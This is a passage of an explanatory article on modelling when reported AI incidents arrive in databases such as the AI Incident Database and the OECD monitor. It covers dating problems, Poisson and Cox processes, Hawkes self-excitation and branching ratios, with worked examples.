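# Modelling the arrival of reported AI incidents: varying rates, self-excitation and power-law decay

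## What do AI incident databases count, and what would random arrival look like?

An AI incident is a harmful or nearly harmful event, or one continuous episode, in which an AI system plays a part. For example, a robotaxi injures a cyclist, police arrest the wrong person after a false face match, or a scammer clones a daughter's voice. Several public databases collect such events, mostly from the news. Entries arrive unevenly, with quiet stretches between clusters, and people who follow the databases want to know what the clusters mean.

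Two kinds of model for events in time can produce clusters. In a Cox process, the underlying rate varies randomly, so many events can fall in a period when the rate is high without influencing one another. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. A model can also combine the two. As of December 2026, nobody has published a fit of the combined model to AI incident data. Abraham and colleagues came closest in April 2026; they considered Hawkes processes but did not use them because their data were too sparse. Any such fit depends on what a database entry represents and how much clustering chance alone produces.

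### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the US non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a news article, a court filing or a social-media post, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. The current rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played a part. As a working test, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near harm counts if something outside the system averted the damage, as when a bank clerk stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count. The editors record what public sources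 allege and do not rule on whether it is true.

Anyone can submit a report, but a small number of people send most of them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of the material comes from people who happen to read about an incident and pass the article on.

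The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the other large source, which is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method. A news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models classify the AI-related groups as incidents, hazards or unrelated news, first from a summary and then article by article, and each group gets the most common label among its articles. Another model compares each new event with the ten existing ones whose summaries are most similar, and merges any that match. The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. This is unrelated to the statistical term *hazard rate*, which below means harmful events per unit of use.

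Both databases distinguish an incident from a report, which is one article or document about it. The AIID held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, roughly four per incident, when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). AIID editors attach a later lawsuit, recall or regulator's letter to the existing incident, however long afterwards it appears. The OECD's pipeline cannot do that reliably because it gathers articles for only four days. The OECD warns that anything published later is likely to become a separate event.

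### Three dates

Each incident has an event date (when it happened), a report date (when someone published a report of it) and an entry date (when the database added it). The gaps between these dates range from days to years, as two entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November 2026 show. A self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, struck a stone wall on 9 November and was in the database within about a week. The other entry concerns a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly began operating in 2022. Prosecutors indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026, and the editors added the incident in November. The two incidents are four years apart by event date but fall in the same week by entry date.

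The AIID's "incident date" is the date of the event when the evidence allows. Otherwise, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the first available of these: the first known harm in an ongoing episode, the first act in a series, the date of a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report and, as a last resort, the publication date of the main article. Some episodes have no good date. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which families were accused of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, or when the harm to families whose children went into foster care could be considered over.

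This matters for modelling bursts, because vague dates cluster on convenient days. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, and the first 122 illustrate the problem. Three have no date, and 14 of the remaining 119 fall on the first of a month, where an even spread would put about four. A few of the 14 dates are surely real, but the surplus seems to come from vague dates, such as "some time in May", being recorded as 1 May. A model fitted to the dates as recorded will show small bursts on those days.

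### The recorded totals

The most quoted totals come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and the annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. For the OECD monitor, it gives a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326.

These counts rise after publication because editors keep adding old incidents. TechRound, citing an earlier count by Cybernews, reported 346 AIID incidents for 2025, sixteen fewer than Stanford's 362, which is itself already too low. Of the 119 dated entries above, which almost certainly came too late for Stanford's count, 37 are dated 2025, and they alone raise that year's total to about 400. The most recent year in any such chart is the least complete, so a dip in that year is weak evidence of a real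 decline.

For 2026, the most recent figures count incidents by entry date. The AIID numbers its incidents in order of entry. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 covers 108 new numbers, compared with 148 for May to July. By mid-November the newest was Incident 1828, so 210 numbers had been added in the three and a half months since July. The pace of entry rose from about 36 a month to about 60. This pace measures editors' output, and Atherton cautions that clusters in it partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The OECD monitor showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest event was dated 10 November 2026, and about 19,565 by 2 December, an increase of about 29 a day.

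### Three factors behind one number

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles a month, causes one harmful event per million miles, and each event has a one-in-five chance of reaching the database. The database will then gain two entries a month on average. In general:

**recorded rate = exposure × hazard rate × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of use per unit of time, such as miles driven or conversations held. The hazard rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident is recorded in the database. Mengesha and colleagues name the same three factors and warn that raw counts mix them.

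A database shows only the product of use, hazard rate and reporting rate. AIID incidents grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025, on Stanford's figures. Use could have grown by 55% while AI systems stayed as safe and journalists as attentive as before. Use could also have tripled while the hazard rate halved, which would give similar growth of 50%. Or more people could have sent in articles while nothing else changed. Analysis of the dates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, whether for a year's growth or for a burst that lasts a month.

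The reporting probability depends on six successive stages, which Mengesha and colleagues describe: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose the record, and then the report must reach the database and fall within its scope. An incident with a 70% chance of passing each stage has only a 12% chance of passing all six. A fatal crash that a regulator investigates passes them all easily, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country hardly ever does.

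The OECD partly corrects for growth in media attention by dividing incidents by all AI-related news events. According to its monitor page, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but according to a conference presentation by the system's developers, the share is stable while absolute numbers rise. The volume of AI news is a poor proxy for exposure, since a product launch or stock-market flotation increases the denominator even if nobody uses AI more. For the OECD monitor, the identity also needs a factor for the number of entries per recorded incident, because one incident can produce several entries.

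### Entries are unequal units

AIID counts the Taiwanese scam ring, with more than 20,000 alleged victims, as one incident. But it counts two sets of fake airport videos from Kosovo as two, Incidents 1515 and 1516, because one set shows voters who support the politician Albin Kurti and the other shows voters who oppose him. Atherton and McGregor also allow separate entries for a campaign and a single episode within it, if both are useful to look up. These choices are reasonable for an archive but awkward for a model that counts every event as one.

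Mengesha and colleagues give an example of how widely the number of recorded incidents can differ from the number of harms. They wanted to count the conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Using a language model to search the AIID, they found two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both 2024 entries concern individual suicides. Of the twelve for 2025, six concern individuals, three describe safety tests that drew harmful answers from chatbots, and three are composite stories. The researchers estimated that the twelve together represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these come from two of the composites, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot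 personas.

Over the same twelve months in the same database, the entries grew sixfold, the individual cases threefold, and the assessed harms at least five-thousandfold. The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated the real quantities from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. Conversations of the relevant kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure therefore tripled, while the hazard rate, the share of these conversations with a harmful response, fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and the researchers' own uncertainty calculation gives only 59% weight to the conclusion that exposure rose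 and the hazard rate fell. The identity can still illustrate what these estimates would imply. If entries grew sixfold, exposure tripled and the hazard rate fell to 0.56 of its former value, then the reporting probability must have grown about 3.6 times. If only the individual cases are counted, the figure is 1.8 times.

The weak point of that sum is the count of two entries for 2024, which could easily have been one or four by chance.

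### What pure chance looks like

The standard model of luck in time is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a given intensity. Cut time into slivers so thin that two events practically never share one. In each sliver an event happens with some tiny probability, whatever happened before. Divide that probability by the length of the sliver and the result is the intensity, written λ: the expected number of events per unit of time at that moment. If λ is constant, a window of length T has an expected count of μ = λT, and the chance of exactly k events in it is

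P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Take the AIID's 362 incidents for 2025 and suppose, purely for illustration, that they arrived in this way. The average is then 0.99 a day. The formula gives:

| Incidents in one day | Expected number of such days in the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135 |
| 1 | 134 |
| 2 | 67 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 or more | 7 |

More than a third of all days have no incidents, and about 29 days in the year have three or more, even though nothing connects the incidents. The gaps between incidents also vary widely. The chance of waiting longer than a time t for the next event is e^(−λt), so short gaps are the most common. More than a fifth of incidents follow the previous one within six hours, but about 18 gaps in the year last more than three days. Monthly counts have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5.5, so the busiest month of the year would typically have about 39 incidents and the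 quietest about 21. The monthly count could therefore nearly double within a year even though the intensity never changed.

To judge whether a record is clumpier than this, statisticians use the dispersion index, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. For a Poisson process of constant intensity the variance equals the mean, so the index is 1. Here are two invented years, each with 362 incidents:

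- **Year A:** 27, 34, 30, 22, 36, 31, 25, 38, 29, 33, 24, 33. The variance is 24.5, the mean 30.2 and the index 0.8.
- **Year B:** 18, 21, 17, 62, 48, 25, 19, 22, 20, 55, 34, 21. The variance is 252, the mean 30.2 and the index 8.4.

If incidents arrived at random with a constant intensity, the index calculated from only twelve months of data would fall between about 0.35 and 2.0 in 95 years out of 100. Year A is consistent with this, but Year B cannot plausibly come from a constant intensity.

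Growth alone can raise the index, so a high value does not show that incidents trigger one another. If the monthly average were 19.4 throughout 2024 and 30.2 throughout 2025, matching Stanford's two totals, and incidents were independent within each year, the index over the 24 months would be about 2.2. That is higher than chance would usually produce at a constant rate. Duplicates also raise the index. If a pipeline splits every incident into three entries in the same month, the mean triples and the variance grows ninefold, so an index of 1 becomes 3.

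Patchy reporting, by contrast, hides bursts. Suppose each incident reaches the database with probability p, independently of the others. A Poisson process that loses events in this way is still a Poisson process, with intensity pλ, so random gaps in coverage don't create bursts. But if the index for all incidents is D, the index for recorded incidents is 1 + p(D − 1). For a database that records one incident in ten, a true index of 5 falls to 1.4, which is indistinguishable from chance in a single year of monthly counts.

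## How does a randomly varying rate produce bursts?

A Cox process, whose intensity varies at random, can produce a year like the invented Year B, with its jump from 17 incidents in March to 62 in April. Simulating one involves drawing a random intensity curve λ(t), then holding it fixed and drawing incidents from a Poisson process with that intensity. Møller's *Properties of spatial Cox process models* describes a simple way to do the second step. The method generates events at a constant intensity K, at least as high as the curve's peak, and keeps each event with probability λ(t)/K, independently of the rest. A larger share of events therefore remains where the curve is high.

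Suppose that in Year B a company releases a new version of a widely used chatbot in April and another in October. Each release attracts users, and the intensity jumps from 20 incidents a month to 59, falls to 41 the month after, and then returns to 20. The twelve monthly counts of Year B differ from these intensities by no more than chance would produce, even though the dispersion index for the whole year is 8.4. A varying rate is therefore enough to produce a burst. The example is not evidence that releases drive real bursts, because the intensities were built to match the counts.

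The incidents in a Cox burst share a cause but do not trigger one another. In April, for example, a lawyer might file a brief full of invented precedents, a student might get dangerous advice about a drug, and a fraudster might use the chatbot to write to pensioners. These people have no connection to one another, and stopping the lawyer in time would not have changed the expected number of other incidents.

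### From broken threads to reinsurance

The statistician David Cox proposed a model of this kind in 1955 for a loom that stops whenever the weft thread breaks. In his model, the rate of stops stays constant for a while and then jumps to another level, as it might if some batches of yarn were weaker than others. *What happened to discrete chaos* (Guttorp and Thorarinsdottir, 2012), a history of these models, traces the idea further back, to Le Cam's work on rainfall in 1947 and Quenouille's on spatial sampling in 1949. Bartlett introduced the name "doubly stochastic" in 1963, because both the rate and the timing of events are random, and Krickeberg apparently coined "Cox process" in 1972.

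Cox's definition does not specify what kind of random path the intensity follows. A common choice is a lognormal intensity, whose logarithm is normally distributed. According to *A tutorial on Palm distributions for spatial point processes* (2015), Coles and Jones introduced this version in astronomy in 1991, and Møller, Syversveen and Waagepetersen introduced it independently in statistics in 1998.

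Basu and Dassios (2002), in *A Cox process with log-normal intensity*, used this model to price stop-loss reinsurance, in which a reinsurer pays the part of an insurer's total claims above an agreed limit. Bursts of claims make a payout more likely, so a model that ignored them would underprice the contract. A lognormal intensity also has the advantage of always being positive. Some earlier models allowed the intensity to fall below zero, which is meaningless for a rate, as De Genaro Dario and Simonis (2011) point out in *Properties of Doubly Stochastic Poisson Process with affine intensity*.

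### The mean and variance of the counts

Divide time into months and, for simplicity, treat the intensity as constant within each month. Call the expected count for a month Λ, and let its logarithm X be normal with mean m and variance s². For any number a, a normal variable satisfies

E[e^(aX)] = exp(am + a²s²/2)

Setting a = 1 gives the mean count:

**μ = E[Λ] = exp(m + s²/2)**

The mean, μ, is higher than the median, exp(m), because a few very busy months pull it up. Setting a = 2 gives E[Λ²] = exp(2m + 2s²), which equals μ² × exp(s²). Subtracting μ² gives the variance of the intensity, μ²(exp(s²) − 1).

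The recorded count N varies for two reasons: the intensity differs from month to month, and chance scatters the count around whatever the intensity happens to be. The two contributions add:

Var(N) = E[Var(N | Λ)] + Var(E[N | Λ])

Once Λ is known, N is a Poisson count whose mean and variance both equal Λ. The first term is therefore E[Λ], or μ, and the second is the variance of Λ:

**Var(N) = μ + μ²(exp(s²) − 1)**

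*Pairwise likelihood estimation of latent autoregressive count models* (Pedeli and Varin, 2018) uses the same formulas for monthly cases of meningococcal disease in Greece and Italy. Dividing the variance by the mean μ gives a dispersion index of 1 + μ(exp(s²) − 1), which exceeds 1 whenever the intensity varies.

Matching Year B's index of 8.4 requires s = 0.47. The median intensity is then 27 incidents a month, and the intensity lies between 17 and 43 in about two months out of three. The next table shows the index for this value of s and two smaller ones, at three volumes: 3 incidents a month, as in a narrow category; 30, the average for the AI Incident Database in 2025; and 326, the OECD monitor's six-month average.

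| s | Intensity one standard deviation above the median | Index at 3 a month | Index at 30 a month | Index at 326 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times the median | 1.03 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times the median | 1.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 0.47 | 1.6 times the median | 1.7 | 8.4 | 81 |

Comparing s between databases is fairer than comparing the index, which depends heavily on volume. A higher index for the OECD monitor than for the AI Incident Database would not show that the monitor's underlying rate is less steady. If every incident has the same chance p of reaching the database, incomplete recording changes m by ln p and leaves s the same. The index falls, but only because smaller counts contain proportionally more chance scatter.

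### Why busy periods last

If each month's intensity were a fresh draw, a busy month would be no more likely than any other to precede another busy month. Real causes last longer, since people who start using a chatbot in April mostly still use it in May. The model captures this through the covariance between periods. Once the intensities of months i and j are fixed, their counts are independent, so any covariance between the counts comes from the intensities. Write c for the covariance of the two log-intensities. The sum of two jointly normal variables is normal, and the rule for E[e^(aX)] then gives

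**Cov(N_i, N_j) = μ_i μ_j (exp(c) − 1)**

Møller's general formula integrates the covariance of the intensity over both periods, so it also covers intensities that change within a month.

To make c fade gradually with time, modellers often let the log-intensity follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which also appears in Basu and Dassios's work. Its equation is

dX = −θ(X − m) dt + σ dW

The first term pulls X back towards its mean m, more strongly the further X is from m. The second continuously adds small random shocks of size σ. The long-run variance is s² = σ²/(2θ), and the covariance between two moments a time t apart is s² × exp(−θt). Observed once a month, the process is a first-order autoregression, in which each month's deviation from m is a fixed fraction φ of the previous month's plus a new shock. Other Gaussian processes work in the same way, with covariances that fade faster or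 more slowly.

With Year B's values, if deviations in log intensity halve every three months (φ = 0.79), an intensity at 1.6 times its median will typically fall to about 1.26 times the median three months later. Monthly counts then have a correlation of 0.68 when they are one month apart and 0.20 when they are six months apart.

Persistence makes annual totals vary much more, because high and low months are less likely to offset each other within a year. With a constant intensity, a yearly total averaging 362 has a standard deviation of 19. Under these assumptions, the standard deviation is about 123, and that of the difference between two neighbouring years is about 150. The rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 would then not be unusual, even with no underlying trend. However, this kind of drift does not explain the longer record well, since annual totals stayed below 100 until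 2022 and a three-month half-life rarely keeps the rate low for that long.

Pedeli and Varin recall a well-known case of drift mistaken for a trend. An ordinary Poisson regression with seasonal terms, fitted to US polio cases from 1970 to 1983, shows a strong, statistically significant decline. The trend is not significant in several models that allow for correlation between months. Drift could also be mistaken for a trend in a few years of AI incident counts.

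Persistence is easy to miss in sparse data. With the same intensity process but an average of only 3 incidents a month, the correlation between neighbouring counts falls from 0.68 to 0.33. *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* (2017) gives the general result that counts are never more strongly correlated than the process that drives them, which can make that process hard to detect. An analyst who splits the AI Incident Database into narrow categories may find little sign of a shared rate even where one exists.

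In a lognormal Cox process, an incident is also evidence about the rate at other times. Learning that an incident happened at one moment multiplies the expected intensity at another by exp(c), where c is now the covariance of the log-intensity between those two moments. With Year B's values, the expected intensity is about 1.25 times the average close to one known incident and about 1.9 times the average close to three. The adjustment applies equally to earlier and later times, so an incident in mid-March raises the estimate for mid-February as much as for mid-April. An incident in March cannot have caused one in February, but both are more likely if the rate was high that season.

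### Why choose a lognormal, and what does it take for granted?

For AI incidents, the main argument for the lognormal is that the recorded rate is a product of exposure, hazard rate and reporting probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(recorded rate) = ln(exposure) + ln(hazard rate) + ln(reporting probability)

The intensity is a product of several factors, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If those logarithms are jointly normal, their sum is normal too. Even if they are not, the sum of many small, independent influences tends towards a normal distribution. The resulting intensity is always positive and skewed to the right, with occasional very busy months.

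The sum also shows how moderate changes combine. Suppose the three logarithms vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.3 for exposure, 0.2 for the hazard rate and 0.3 for the reporting probability. Their variances add up to 0.22, so s is 0.47, the value for Year B. Now suppose that exposure and reporting probability have a correlation of 0.5, because a launch attracts journalists as well as users. The value of s rises to 0.56 and the index rises from 8.4 to about 12, even though no single factor has become more variable.

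This argument makes the lognormal a reasonable starting point, but no data on AI incidents yet support it. The argument relies on only three factors, and nobody has shown that the logarithm of any of them is close to normal. A reporting probability cannot be exactly lognormal, because it cannot exceed 1 and a lognormal variable has no upper limit. A database's total also combines very different streams, such as car crashes, voice-cloning scams and false arrests. Even if each stream had a lognormal intensity, the sum of those intensities generally would not be lognormal, although Møller shows that a sum of independent Cox processes is still a Cox process.

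If incidents reach the database after independent random delays, Møller's results imply that the entry dates also follow a Cox process, but with a smoothed intensity that is no longer exactly lognormal. Delays of several months would spread the entry dates for a sharp burst of incidents over much of a year.

The simplest version also assumes that m and s stay constant, which is hard to believe for a technology whose use is growing so fast. Pedeli and Varin's model can relax this assumption by letting the average log-intensity depend on measured quantities, such as the number of users, so that only the unexplained part is random. The assumption that past incidents don't affect the rate is harder to relax. De Genaro Dario and Simonis describe the process behind a Cox intensity as exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the events being modelled. This assumption fails if past incidents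 change the later rate, for example because a chatbot's developer tightens its safeguards after a death or newspapers assign more reporters to the subject.

### Gamma and shot-noise intensities

The best-known alternative to the lognormal is the gamma distribution, which is also positive and skewed. If a month's intensity has a gamma distribution with mean μ and variance aμ², the month's count has a negative binomial distribution with mean μ and variance μ + aμ². Guttorp and Thorarinsdottir credit the statistician Bertil Matérn with observing that the counts of a Cox process are negative binomial only if the intensity, added up over the period, has a gamma distribution. The negative binomial has a simple formula, whereas calculating the probability of a count under a lognormal intensity requires numerical integration.

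Setting a = exp(s²) − 1 gives the two models the same mean and variance, and *A simulation study comparing likelihood and non-likelihood approaches* (2008) notes that their distributions have similar shapes. They differ mainly at the extremes. With Year B's mean and variance, the intensity exceeds 90 incidents a month about one month in 200 under the lognormal and one in 450 under the gamma. It falls below 10 about one month in 60 under the lognormal and one in 23 under the gamma. A few years of monthly counts would hardly distinguish the models, but the choice between them affects estimates of how bad the worst month could be.

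Other fields offer little reason to insist on the lognormal. *Generalised Linear Models Driven by Latent Processes* (Barreto-Souza and Chan, 2026) describes the lognormal autoregression as the usual choice in the literature, but its examples, measles cases in a German state and layers of glacial sediment, suggest that a gamma version may do better.

*Lognormal and Gamma Mixed Negative Binomial Regression* (2012) gives two reasons why counts vary more than a Poisson process allows: heterogeneity, or differences in the underlying rate, and contagion, in which one event leads to another. A good negative binomial fit therefore does not establish that the rate varied independently of earlier events.

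A shot-noise intensity describes the effect of a chatbot's release more directly. Outside shocks arrive at random times, and each raises the intensity by an amount that then fades. If a shock raises the intensity by y and the effect fades exponentially at rate δ, the shock produces y/δ extra incidents on average. For example, if a release initially adds one incident a day and its effect has a mean lifetime of 40 days, it leads to about 40 extra incidents. *Pricing of catastrophe reinsurance and derivatives using the Cox process* (Dassios and Jang, 2003) applies this kind of intensity to insurance claims from catastrophes, where one storm can damage thousands of houses.

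The two models produce bursts of different shapes. If the log-intensity follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the rate has no sudden jumps, and busy periods build up as gradually as they fade. This suits a product that spreads by word of mouth. With shot noise, the rate jumps at each shock and then declines, which suits a product that reaches hundreds of millions of existing users overnight.

Shot noise can also be described without a varying rate. Guttorp and Thorarinsdottir explain that if the shocks form a Poisson process, the result is identical to a cluster process of the kind that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott used for galaxies in 1952. Each shock produces a Poisson-distributed number of events, scattered independently around it. Neyman had started in 1939 with potato beetles, which lay masses of eggs at random places in a field, so the larvae from each mass appear as a group. No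 larva produces another. A chatbot release corresponds to the egg mass and the incidents to the larvae. The release does not appear in the incident database, so an analyst who has only the incident dates must infer when it happened.

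## How can one incident raise the rate of the next?

Events in a Hawkes process, unlike Neyman's beetle larvae, can produce further events, which can produce more in turn. Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, worked out the theory of such processes. The intensity at time t depends on everything that has happened so far:

**λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)**

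The sum covers every event before t, and tᵢ is the time of event i. The kernel φ gives how much an event raises the intensity and how that effect fades. From here on, μ stands for the background rate instead of a mean count. The background rate is the intensity that would remain if events did not influence one another. If φ is zero everywhere, the model is a Poisson process with constant intensity.

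The intensity of a Hawkes process can be calculated exactly from its parameters and the dates of past events, whereas the intensity of a Cox process is hidden. According to *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024), most users choose an exponential kernel, φ(t) = αe^(−βt). Seismologists often prefer a power law, which fades far more slowly.

Take an invented category of scam with a background rate of 0.2 incidents a day, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Each incident raises the intensity by 0.1 a day, and after five days 37% of that effect remains. Incidents happen on 3, 8 and 10 March, with none before. Just before the third incident, the first is seven days old and the second two days old, so the intensity is

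0.2 + 0.1 × e^(−1.4) + 0.1 × e^(−0.4) = 0.2 + 0.025 + 0.067 = 0.292

| Date | Intensity just before | Intensity just after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 8 March | 0.237 | 0.337 |
| 10 March | 0.292 | 0.392 |
| 15 March (no incident) | 0.271 | 0.271 |

With an exponential kernel, all past effects fade at the same rate, so it is enough to track their total. After the third incident, the intensity is 0.192 above the background. Five days later, 37% of that excess, or 0.071, is left.

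Each term's share of the sum is the probability that the third incident came from that source. The background supplied 0.2 of the 0.292, so there is a 69% chance that the incident arose independently. There is a 23% chance that the incident of 8 March triggered it, and an 8% chance that the one of 3 March did. These probabilities hold only if the model and its parameters are right, and the dates alone cannot establish what caused any particular incident.

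### Family trees of incidents

Hawkes and Oakes, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process* (1974), proved that any self-exciting process with a stable, finite average rate is equivalent to a collection of family trees. Background events arrive as a Poisson process with intensity μ. Each event, whether background or triggered, then has a Poisson-distributed number of direct offspring. The mean of that distribution is the branching ratio n, which equals the total area under the kernel. For the exponential kernel, n = α/β, which is 0.5 in the scam example. The kernel's shape determines how long after their parent the offspring arrive.

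The grandchildren are easy to forget. Laub and colleagues report that a simulation recipe they had published in 2015 generated offspring only for the background events, and that the mistake spread to two later publications. With n = 0.5, that recipe would give an average of 1.5 events per tree. The right answer counts every generation. A background event has n children on average, n² grandchildren, and so on, so the mean size of a cascade, including the event that started it, is

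1 + n + n² + n³ + … = **1/(1 − n)**

If each event directly triggers n others on average, with n below 1, the average cascade has 1/(1 − n) events, including the background event that starts it. This is 2 when n is 0.5 and 10 when n is 0.9. When the average is large, most cascades are much smaller than it. The chance that an event triggers nothing is e^(−n), so even at n = 0.9, 41% of background events trigger no others.

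The average rate follows in one step, which *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026) sets out for episodes of pain in sickle cell disease. Call the long-run average rate Λ. Each event triggers n more on average, so triggered events arrive at a rate of nΛ. Adding the background gives Λ = μ + nΛ, and therefore

**Λ = μ/(1 − n)**

So the scams average 0.4 a day, twice their background rate. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) notes that the branching ratio is also the fraction of all events that earlier events triggered.

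The dispersion index takes a little more work. Let S be the size of a cascade. In a window long enough to contain nearly every cascade whole, the count is the sum of a Poisson number of independent cascade sizes. If the average number of cascades is a, such a sum has mean a × E[S] and variance a × E[S²], so the index is E[S²]/E[S]. To find E[S²], note that a cascade consists of its first event plus the cascades that its direct offspring begin. The number of direct offspring is Poisson with mean n, so the same rule gives Var(S) = n × E[S²]. The variance of S is also E[S²] − 1/(1 − n)². Setting the two equal gives E[S²] = 1/(1 − n)³, and dividing by the mean size gives

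**long-window dispersion index = 1/(1 − n)²**

| Branching ratio n | Mean cascade size | Dispersion index | Background rate behind 30 incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 | 1.5 |

As n approaches 1, small changes in n have a large effect on the average rate. Raising n from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the rate by 2%, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 increases it by 25%. Bursts also last longer. With the exponential kernel, the effect of a whole cascade decays at rate β(1 − n). If each incident's direct influence lasts five days on average, bursts fade over ten days at n = 0.5 and over a hundred days at n = 0.95.

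At n = 1, each event triggers one more on average, and with a steady background the expected rate grows without limit. Above 1, some cascades never end, although at n = 1.2 about 69% of all cascades still die out. A real category of AI incident could stay above 1 only for a while, because eventually scammers run out of new victims or someone closes the loophole.

### Reading n from counts

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, turn the last formula round to estimate n from nothing more than counts:

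n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

This formula gives n = 0.65 for the invented Year B, which had an index of 8.4. Earlier incidents would then have triggered about two thirds of the year's total. But two chatbot releases produced the same counts with no triggering. The formula also gives n = 0.33 for the two-year example, which had an index of 2.2 even though its incidents were independent and only the average grew. Any excess variance raises the formula's estimate of self-excitation, whatever the true source. Hawkes's original paper includes a self-exciting process with the same means and covariances as a Cox process.

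Even when the Hawkes model is correct, the estimate of n depends on the length of the window. Short windows split cascades and miss part of the clustering. For the scam example, where the true n is 0.5, the formula would give about 0.26 from weekly counts and 0.43 from monthly ones, however many years of data were available. Longer windows reduce this bias but leave fewer counts from which to estimate the variance. Hardiman and Bouchaud recommend a window long enough to capture most of the correlation but short enough to give a reliable variance.

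Research on financial markets shows that the choice of window length can greatly change the estimate of the branching ratio, n. Earlier researchers fitted exponential Hawkes models to price changes in futures on the S&P 500 share index and found that n rose from about 0.25 in 1998 to 0.65 in 2010. They concluded that the market was reacting more and more to itself. Hardiman and Bouchaud reproduced the rise with a window of fixed length, but n stayed constant when they halved the window every 18 months to keep pace with faster trading. With ever longer windows, n approached 1.

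They also describe fits that went wrong because the exchange had bundled events under a single timestamp, so the model mostly reflected the bundling. In AI incident data, the surplus of incidents dated to the first of the month could likewise show up in a Hawkes model as very fast triggering.

### What could one incident do to cause another?

n has a physical meaning only if the first incident changes the chance of the second. The most obvious way this can happen is copying. Suppose a gang uses a cloned voice to persuade a finance clerk to transfer money, and a second gang reads about the fraud and tries the same script elsewhere. The second fraud is an offspring of the first. If both gangs had instead independently downloaded the same new voice-cloning tool, neither fraud would have triggered the other.

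The second situation may well be common. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers had copied and modified deepfake tools thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub before any body existed to govern them. Ready access to tools makes imitation easier, but it also produces many similar incidents among people who have never heard of one another, so a resemblance between two scams is weak evidence of copying. Better evidence would be a shared script, a tutorial that cites the earlier case, or an offender's own account.

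The AI Incident Database might also undercount copies. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes the database's category of "variants", events whose causes, harms and systems resemble those of an incident already in the database. If editors file a copied scam as a variant of the original, it is not listed as a separate incident, and an estimate of n from incident dates will be too low.

Triggering can also be mechanical. A robotaxi that stops suddenly in a fast lane may cause a collision behind it. *Data-inspired modeling of accidents in traffic flow networks using the Hawkes process* (2023) uses self-excitation to model ordinary road accidents, where one crash raises the risk of another. The same can happen more slowly with software. If a chatbot invents a court ruling that ends up on a website, a second chatbot may retrieve it and a lawyer may then cite it.

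Some incidents lower the rate of later ones. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Abraham and colleagues show that its collisions in California's mandatory records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the standard Hawkes process the kernel cannot be negative, so an incident cannot make the next one less likely. Laub and colleagues describe nonlinear versions in which it can. For fleets that one company can suspend, a model that doesn't allow incidents to lower the rate omits what may be the largest effect of a serious crash.

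### Errors passed from one stage to the next

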